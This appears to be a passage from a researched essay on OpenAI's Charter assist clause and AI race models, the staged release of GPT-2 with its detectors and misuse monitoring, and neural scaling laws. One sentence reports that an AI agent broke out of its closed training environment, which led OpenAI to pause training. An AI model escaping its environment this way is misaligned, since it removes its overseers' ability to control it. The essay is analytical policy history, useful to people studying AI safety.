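OpenAI would also have to know how much progress the rival had made. Anthropic kept most of the best evidence about its pace out of METR's published assessment in 2026, and it would have even more reason to withhold such evidence from a competitor.

Estimating the odds is harder still, because the forecast has to cover most of the economy's work as well as the rival's next model. One competent forecaster could give a laboratory a 20% chance of success and another could give it 60%. OpenAI did not say whose estimate would count, and it offered the two-year figure only as an example of what a typical condition "might be".

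Assistance could mean lending researchers and computing power, or not training a competing model. The strongest interpretation comes from a draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019, when OpenAI was creating a for-profit company. According to the draft, OpenAI was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if its investors got little or nothing. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial returns. But the other organization would also have to agree to a merger, and it might refuse if it was about to build AGI.

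### The two-year trigger in numbers

Suppose a project has the same chance *p* of building AGI each year until it succeeds. Its chance of succeeding within two years is

1 − (1 − *p*)²

This is more than one half only if *p* is above 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%.

| Chance each year | Chance within two years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 28% | 80% |
| 25% | 44% | 94% |
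| 30% | 51% | 97% |

A project with a steady 25% chance each year will very probably build AGI within ten years, yet it never meets the condition.

Sudden progress makes the problem worse. If a project has a 5% chance of building AGI each year, and in March one of its researchers has an idea that makes AGI likely by June, its chance of success within two years jumps from about 10% to well over half. OpenAI then has three months to find out, decide whether the project is careful enough, and negotiate an agreement. If the project keeps the idea secret, OpenAI may learn of it only when the system is finished.

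The trigger works better if the odds rise smoothly, but it is still not reliable. Suppose the yearly chances of success are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The chance of success within the next two years first passes one half at the start of the fourth year, when it reaches 58%. By then, there is already a 32% chance that the project has succeeded.

Smooth progress may also keep several laboratories level. Suppose, for simplicity, that three laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of building AGI each year. Each has a 36% chance of success within two years, so none meets the condition, but there is a 74% chance that at least one will build AGI in that time. If their yearly chances all rise to 30%, all three meet the condition at once. If OpenAI is one of the three, the clause gives it no way to choose which of the others to assist and no clear reason to stop competing, since neither is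 ahead of it.

The clause therefore works best when the final stage is visible and one careful project is clearly ahead. Gradual progress makes the final stage easier to see, but it gives competitors time to copy each step and keep up. A sudden jump can produce a clear leader, but it leaves OpenAI little time to help that project.

OpenAI could have avoided some of these difficulties by acting sooner, since the 50% figure was only an example. The promise might also help without ever taking effect, if it convinced other laboratories that OpenAI would rather see them succeed safely than beat them.

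### A model of racing and safety

Five years before the Charter, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had analysed why such attitudes matter. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting precautions helps a team to finish first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

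A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* of the time. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

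*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own precautions, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 1, so that the greatest possible advantage in capability is worth as much as dropping all precautions, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

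| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams also reduces it, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust and encouraging teams to merge. The assist clause could do both. In the model, merging the only two teams ends the race and its danger, but merging two of five hostile teams only reduces the risk from 83% to 80% when all teams know each other's capabilities. The promise made sense when OpenAI was mainly worried about Google, but it is less useful with several strong competitors.

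In the model, risk is always lowest when teams have no information about anyone's progress, which is awkward for a clause that requires OpenAI to track its rivals' progress. However, the model leaves out OpenAI's promise to stop competing in response to that information.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.6 takes 60% of full precautions, and one with a lead of 0.1 takes 10%. The clause is easiest to apply when one project is far ahead, but in this model such a project already takes more precautions. The danger is greatest in a close race, when OpenAI would find it hardest to decide which project to help.

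The model is simple and depends on a strong assumption about takeoff. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful, so the race has a single finish line and a very valuable first prize. If Christiano was right about gradual progress, the first AGI would be only slightly better than several systems already in use. Finishing first would then be worth less, and labs would have less reason to take risks to do it. OpenAI was worried about the kind of finish the model describes, but the clause it wrote in the Charter depends on a gradual approach to that finish.

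Later researchers studied races that unfold over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of rounds, and those who act safely give up some payoff and move more slowly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people in a similar race, where they chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long it would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

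The experimenters concluded that fear of falling behind, an opponent's behaviour and people's own early choices can all lead them to choose unsafe development. The participants were playing a game, so the result may not apply to companies. But it suggests that OpenAI's promise would be hard to keep, because the company would have to honour it when it was losing and most tempted to cut corners.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race, so even a self-interested country or company may do better by holding back. This disputes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing can use to describe a contest between two powers, where racing corresponds to betrayal. On the paper's view, the assist clause would require less sacrifice than it appears to.

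### From the clause to shared limits, 2026

In March 2026, critics argued that OpenAI had met its Charter's condition for stopping and should no longer compete. They would be right only if a rival that OpenAI accepted as value-aligned was ahead of it and had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Forecasts gave some support on timing. Later that year, Lifland and colleagues expected that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, though that is a narrower achievement than AGI as the Charter defines it.

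The evidence for a clear leader was weaker. OpenAI and Google had traded the record on Epoch AI's index back and forth, which looks like a close race. OpenAI could reasonably have answered that no single project stood out, but it could have said the same at almost any point, so the promise is very hard to enforce.

In *Our principles* (26 April 2026), Altman listed five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to stop competing. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with other AGI developers, governments and international bodies until they had dealt with serious safety problems well enough to go on. He also called the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 misplaced.

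Under the 2018 clause, OpenAI would stop competing and the other project would carry on. In Altman's version, everyone works on the problem and then OpenAI continues. One advantage of his version is that nobody has to identify a leader or estimate the date of AGI. But Altman was describing what he expected to happen, not making a commitment as OpenAI had in the Charter.

Altman promised in the same text to be open about changes to OpenAI's operating principles, but he did not mention the clause, and the company did not withdraw it at the time. A copy of the Charter page from 24 June 2026 still has the full promise, including the two-year trigger. The wording matches AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, a separate copy in a collection of AI governance documents. OpenAI did not explain how this specific promise fitted with the looser expectation it had published on another page.

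OpenAI's later statements moved further towards joint action. In a plan published in mid-2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for coordination that could include "slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder. The plan also set OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI researcher, which could speed up that development.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The next day, Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, described an interview in which Altman wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside and hinted that a coordinated plan might come soon. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements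 and incident reporting.

OpenAI also slowed down on its own for a time. In September it suspended training and tests of its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". In a separate notice, OpenAI described a narrower hold on its largest planned training run while smaller runs continued. Neither step was a response to a rival's lead. The September pause followed a safety failure at OpenAI itself, which a company can recognise much more easily than a competitor's odds of building AGI.

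On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In 2018, Brockman had rejected a down-to-the-wire race, and the two now wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They proposed that all leading laboratories be subject to "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a laboratory would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

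Shared limits suit a close race better than the assist clause does, because they apply to every laboratory at once. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested agreements of this kind in 2013. Their model also shows why someone has to check compliance. Take two teams at full enmity that don't know their capabilities, with *μ* again at 1:

| What the teams do | First team's chance of a safe win | Second team's chance of a safe win | Chance of disaster |
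|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The first secretly cuts safety to 82% | 54% | 33% | 12% |
| Both keep cutting until neither gains | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Both teams do much better by keeping the agreement than by racing, but either can gain a little by cheating alone. As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh, since the proposal would at least put the burden of proof on the developer, but no laboratory could be found in breach until the limit was specified and someone was assigned to check it.

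The limits also depend on gradual progress within each lab. If the thresholds are ten points apart on some scale and one training run adds twenty-five, the new model passes at least two thresholds before anyone can test it against the first. Developers would need to predict a model's score before training it, and the score would have to track the abilities that make a model hard to control. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

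## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. It released the others over the next nine months while studying their effects, a method it came to call staged release. OpenAI's present leadership and people who worked on GPT-2 disagree about why the company was so careful, particularly about whether it was preparing for a sudden jump to AGI.

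### What OpenAI held back, and why

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. It could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. The model did much worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

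OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave misuse as the main reason for withholding the larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It also withheld the training code and data.

The other reason was practice, since OpenAI thought AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It quoted the prediction in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications of such systems.

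| Month in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and further research results |

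(OpenAI's first posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

The company first used the term "staged release" in May, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models so that people had time to assess them and evaluate the effects of each stage. By then it was also sharing the two largest versions with outside researchers. Its standard agreement required them to report every four weeks and to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher.

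### How credible readers found the text

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collected what OpenAI and its partners had learned by November. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the reader surveys. In their first study, GPT-2 continued a New York Times article and a person chose the few most readable of its twenty attempts. Readers called the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time and those of the two larger versions about 75%, a rate statistically similar to the real article's. In its August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI cited credibility ratings of 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the Times in one group of readers, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

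For the second survey, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor, because a spammer producing thousands of stories would not choose them by hand. Each of the three larger versions generated 300 stories, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. The researchers recruited 200 people online for each version. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale of 1 to 4. The researchers added up each person's ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

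The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest, which is just under 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the two largest versions could be due to chance, although 19 readers gave the largest full marks on every question and only 14 did so for the 774-million version. Many readers excused mistakes because the story seemed plausible overall, though one complained about a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the text.

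OpenAI treated the last increase, only 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest version. This is reasonable, but every story in the survey began from the same sentence about a seized North Korean ship, so the survey provides little evidence about phishing or impersonation. Comparing each version only with the one before it also makes every step look small. The increase from the 355-million-parameter version, the largest that OpenAI had released before August, to the largest version was 0.84 points, more than four times as much.

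### Detecting the text

OpenAI's best detector was a separate language model, RoBERTa, trained to tell GPT-2's writing from human writing. In a test on 5,000 passages from the web and 5,000 from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, it classified about 95% correctly. It did worse on passages shorter than about 70 words.

An accuracy of 95% is too low for a website that wants to remove machine-written posts automatically. Suppose that 1% of a million posts come from GPT-2 and that the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five of every six flagged posts were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written. In August, OpenAI wrote that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and in November it recommended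 combining the detector with human judgement and data about accounts, such as how fast they post.

The detector was also a small test of the transfer claim. When researchers trained it on text from the smallest GPT-2, it was 99.2% accurate on that model's writing and 85.0% accurate on the largest model's. When the largest model also used a different sampling method, accuracy fell to 50.2%, about the same as guessing. Training on the largest model's text and testing on the smaller models' worked much better. So a defence developed only on the weaker model would have worked less well once the stronger one came out.

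OpenAI could avoid this problem because it had already built the stronger system. In May it published sample texts from all four versions, which let other people develop detectors for the largest one six months before anyone could download it. This head start was probably the clearest practical benefit of the delay.

### Looking for misuse

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism tested whether GPT-2 could write propaganda. They further trained four copies, one each on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and had each produce about fifty texts from a phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. The texts soon picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the right ideology, though one from the far-right copy briefly attacked Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. An existing detector, GROVER,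 missed most of the texts. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be good grounds for suspicion.

It was harder to tell whether anyone was misusing GPT-2. OpenAI's staff watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing the model, which they attributed to the press coverage, but it had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no code for either.

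This search was informative about amateurs but much less so about governments and organised criminals, who don't plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of the period, so a lack of misuse couldn't show much about the largest.

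### What the critics said in 2019

Withholding GPT-2 broke an established custom. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers were expected to publish their software along with their papers so that others could check the results and build on them. A trained model counted as part of the scientific record, even though anyone who downloaded it could also use it for practical purposes.

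Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described the reaction five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that some people saw the release as strange marketing, some saw it as a betrayal of the openness in the company's name, and some thought OpenAI's staff were naive people making claims about a world they didn't understand.

The suspicion of marketing had some basis, since OpenAI had sought the publicity. In an 80,000 Hours interview on the day of the announcement, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark compared OpenAI to a manufacturer that opens its press campaign by admitting that its lawnmower leaks oil. He hoped that giving journalists a risk to write about would lead to a better discussion. Miles Brundage, who also worked on policy at OpenAI, said that other laboratories had withheld results before, but that this time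 OpenAI had given misuse as its reason and invited debate. Their comments explain the publicity, but they would not satisfy a critic who thought the danger was exaggerated.

Another objection came from Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who argued that releasing large generators would help people defend themselves against fake news. They based this on GROVER, a model they had built that both wrote and detected fake news. It recognised its own writing and that of its smaller versions with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release enables misuse too and that no defence is impenetrable. They also had evidence against the technical part of the argument, because RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did.

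Delaying release could also achieve little if other people built the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that OpenAI could not rely on secrecy once it had described the model.

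When OpenAI released the last version in November, other developers had already published larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, practicing staged release had become a more important reason for the plan than preventing misuse.

Clark later suspected that the slow release encouraged copying, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also cited a rough estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost about $250 in 2024, a drop that meant nobody could have restricted models of that size for long.

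### The argument over what it meant

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress is discontinuous, developers can only practise for that moment, by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. By 2025, it saw progress as continuous and the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

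The wording of this passage varies. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release the model". The version now on OpenAI's site reads "initially didn't release", which is closer to what happened.

Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected publicly in posts quoted in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He wrote that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and he said "none of it" had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He worried that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

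The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the company's motives. The February announcement is about people misusing a text generator, and concern about automated spam doesn't require a theory of AGI. In an interview that day, Brundage rejected the idea that AI would be unimportant until it was suddenly a huge deal, and said there was growing evidence for "a more sort of gradual world". That was one employee's opinion, but he gave it six years before the dispute. Clark and his colleagues were worried because they expected a trend to continue. He remembers that they looked at GPT-2 and saw all the successors that someone could build by making it larger.

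OpenAI's version is partly true, because the company did present the decision partly as a rehearsal. But a rehearsal is useful whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, and in February 2019 OpenAI expected its safety concerns to "grow over time". Some of its leaders had taken seriously the idea that AGI could arrive suddenly. Sutskever, who co-wrote the announcement, had written in 2017 about possibly waking up to AGI. OpenAI's 2025 account may therefore be right about what some of its staff used to believe but wrong about why the company released GPT-2 in stages.

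Brundage's account of the method is right from May onwards. It is harder to confirm for February, when OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months and announced no further versions. The employees involved may already have had stages in mind.

Staged release also differs from iterative deployment in that it doesn't require any assumption about the pace of AI progress. All four versions of GPT-2 existed before the first one came out, so OpenAI could test the largest directly. A company that releases one system to learn about the next has to predict the behaviour of something it hasn't built. The success of the GPT-2 release is therefore weak evidence that iterative deployment would work.

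Stopping was also difficult, because OpenAI could withhold the next version but could not recall one that people had already downloaded. This weakens thezvi's defense of the release as a way to test for harm while OpenAI could still "turn the damn thing off". In August, OpenAI said that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plans, but it did not say how serious they would have to be.

In April 2026, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he described as one of the most important things the company had figured out. In the 2025 version, iterative deployment had replaced the thinking behind GPT-2. Altman, like Brundage, described it as growing out of that thinking. The plan in the May 2019 update to evaluate each stage before the next supports them both.

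"Misplaced" is fair to the extent that OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in 2019. Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, mostly with much better models released far later. He thought the most disruptive use so far was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text to make money. OpenAI had likewise reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. The staff were wrong about the timing and missed an important case, but they could not have known in February 2019 that the largest version would do so little harm.

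## Scaling laws and predictable progress, 2020 to 2022

In January 2020, two months after OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, the company's researchers published formulas for how much better larger models would be at predicting text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that prediction errors shrink smoothly as developers use larger models, more training text or more computing power (compute). Christiano had argued for gradual progress from economics and the history of technology. The new formulas were based on measurements, but they covered only prediction errors.

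### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text when pretraining ends.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a test passage, an evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, then averages the results. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, so the loss is 2.30. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model did as badly as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. This is why researchers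 also call the loss log-perplexity. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because people don't write predictably enough.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the parameters that store the vocabulary. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Three formulas fitted the loss *L*:

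*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *C* the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The first two formulas apply when nothing else limits the model's performance, and the third when developers choose the best model size for their compute budget. The fits covered six orders of magnitude in *N*, more than two in *D* and eight in *C*.

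All three are power laws, so multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor. For compute the factor is 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million.

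The shape of a network had little effect on its loss. One network could be forty times as wide for its depth as another of the same size and reach nearly the same loss. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on the web text used for training. The type of network did matter to some extent, since LSTMs, an older type, matched transformers at the start of a passage but fell behind later in it. These results were encouraging for anyone who wondered whether known methods would keep improving, and they gave the resemblance claim some of its first quantitative support.

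Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from a theory of molecules, but there was no comparable theory for language models. The researchers warned that without one it was difficult to know when to trust the formulas.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) identified a point at which its own formulas contradicted each other. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The paper concluded that the laws had to break down at or before that point, and speculated that transformers might by then have learned all the reliable information in human text.

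### How laboratories used the laws

GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2. With an exponent of 0.076, that increase should lower the loss by about 30% if data and training time are not a constraint. OpenAI could make this estimate before paying to train the model, but the estimate meant extending the formula to a network about a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had trained.

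The laws also helped laboratories divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) summarised the 2020 advice that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The advice was also to stop training while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Most laboratories followed the general approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3.

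A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size in advance. Scaling laws let engineers choose it using results from small, cheap models. Engineers could also extrapolate from the early part of a training curve to estimate roughly where the loss would end up. By 2022, laboratories had good reason to expect that a model's final loss would usually be close to what they had predicted.

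### A correction from DeepMind

The advice about budgets turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a different formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited training data.

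In one of their three methods, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. At every budget, one size gave the lowest loss, because a smaller model couldn't learn enough and a larger one saw too little text. They then extended the pattern to Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest they had tested. All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times.

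Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. Engineers usually reduce it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and treated losses measured partway through as the final losses of shorter runs. But the learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than those of a short run with a schedule set for its length. This distorted the comparison between small and large budgets, making it seem that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule made little difference, but only for models trained until they stopped improving. They had also used many models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

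The two sets of advice lead to very different models. These are rough estimates for GPT-3's compute, using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token:

| Plan | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 laws | 310 billion | 170 billion |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| 2022 rule of about 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion |

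DeepMind tested its rule by building Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

The correction contained a mistake of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The formula that DeepMind had fitted to its results implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Its error ranges were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed the cause, which was that the fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding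 them up and so stopped too early. The refitted formula is

*L* = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2085 / *D*^0.366

It gives a best ratio of about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. The ratio hardly changes with budget because the two exponents are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. The formula also shows what was wrong with the earlier models:

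| Model | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

On Gopher's data, a model would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters, and nearly eight times Gopher's compute, to match Chinchilla. So a fitting error in a smooth law had hidden a large improvement that laboratories could have made with the same compute. Once DeepMind published the correction, anyone could make that improvement immediately. The new balance between model size and data also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found at large scale, which arose because they had assumed data would grow much more slowly than compute.

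Laboratories later trained small models on far more data than the 20-to-1 rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Loss, abilities and effects on the world

Even a perfectly fitted scaling law predicts only the average loss over many tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model suddenly goes from guessing these digits to getting them all right. Its loss on them falls from 2.3 to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023. Kaplan and colleagues found that repeating a training run with a different random seed could change the loss by about 0.02, so nobody would notice the new ability on a loss curve.

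"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what seem to be qualitative changes in what a model can do. It quoted the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different" and drew a comparison with economies, whose smooth growth does not reveal the inventions behind it. Emergent abilities could therefore appear without any break in the loss curve.

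Chinchilla's results show that a model's loss is only loosely connected to its exam performance. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best model would score 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed their June 2023 forecast in March 2022. But it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, despite having a lower loss. The two models also produced toxic text at about the same rate, so Chinchilla's lower loss had not made it noticeably safer in this respect.

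A model's effects on the world are even harder to predict from its loss, because they also depend on what the model costs to run and what people do with it. OpenAI could measure GPT-2's loss precisely, but it expected misuse years too early. The scaling laws would have given a laboratory good evidence that loss would improve gradually, weaker evidence about any particular ability, and almost none about the consequences of release.

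### Compute and the calendar

The scaling laws do not include time, so how fast loss falls from year to year depends on how quickly companies add compute and improve their methods. If a laboratory multiplies its compute by four every year, the 2020 formula predicts that its loss will fall by about 7% a year. If a second laboratory adds no compute for two years and then multiplies it by 64 in the third, its loss stays level and then drops by 19% all at once. Both laboratories follow the same law and reach the same loss after three years, but only the first makes gradual progress.

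Better methods also lower loss without extra compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of this effect, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small experiments. Better data gave the same improvement as 12 times the compute, and better models gave the same improvement as 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, compute needs halved about every 13 months, which is slower than the other estimates. The discrepancy is hard to interpret because Patel and Han measured scores on easy tests instead of loss, and their budgets were tiny by the standards of leading laboratories.

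### OpenAI publishes its loss history

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, described most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a large body of data. He proposed using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

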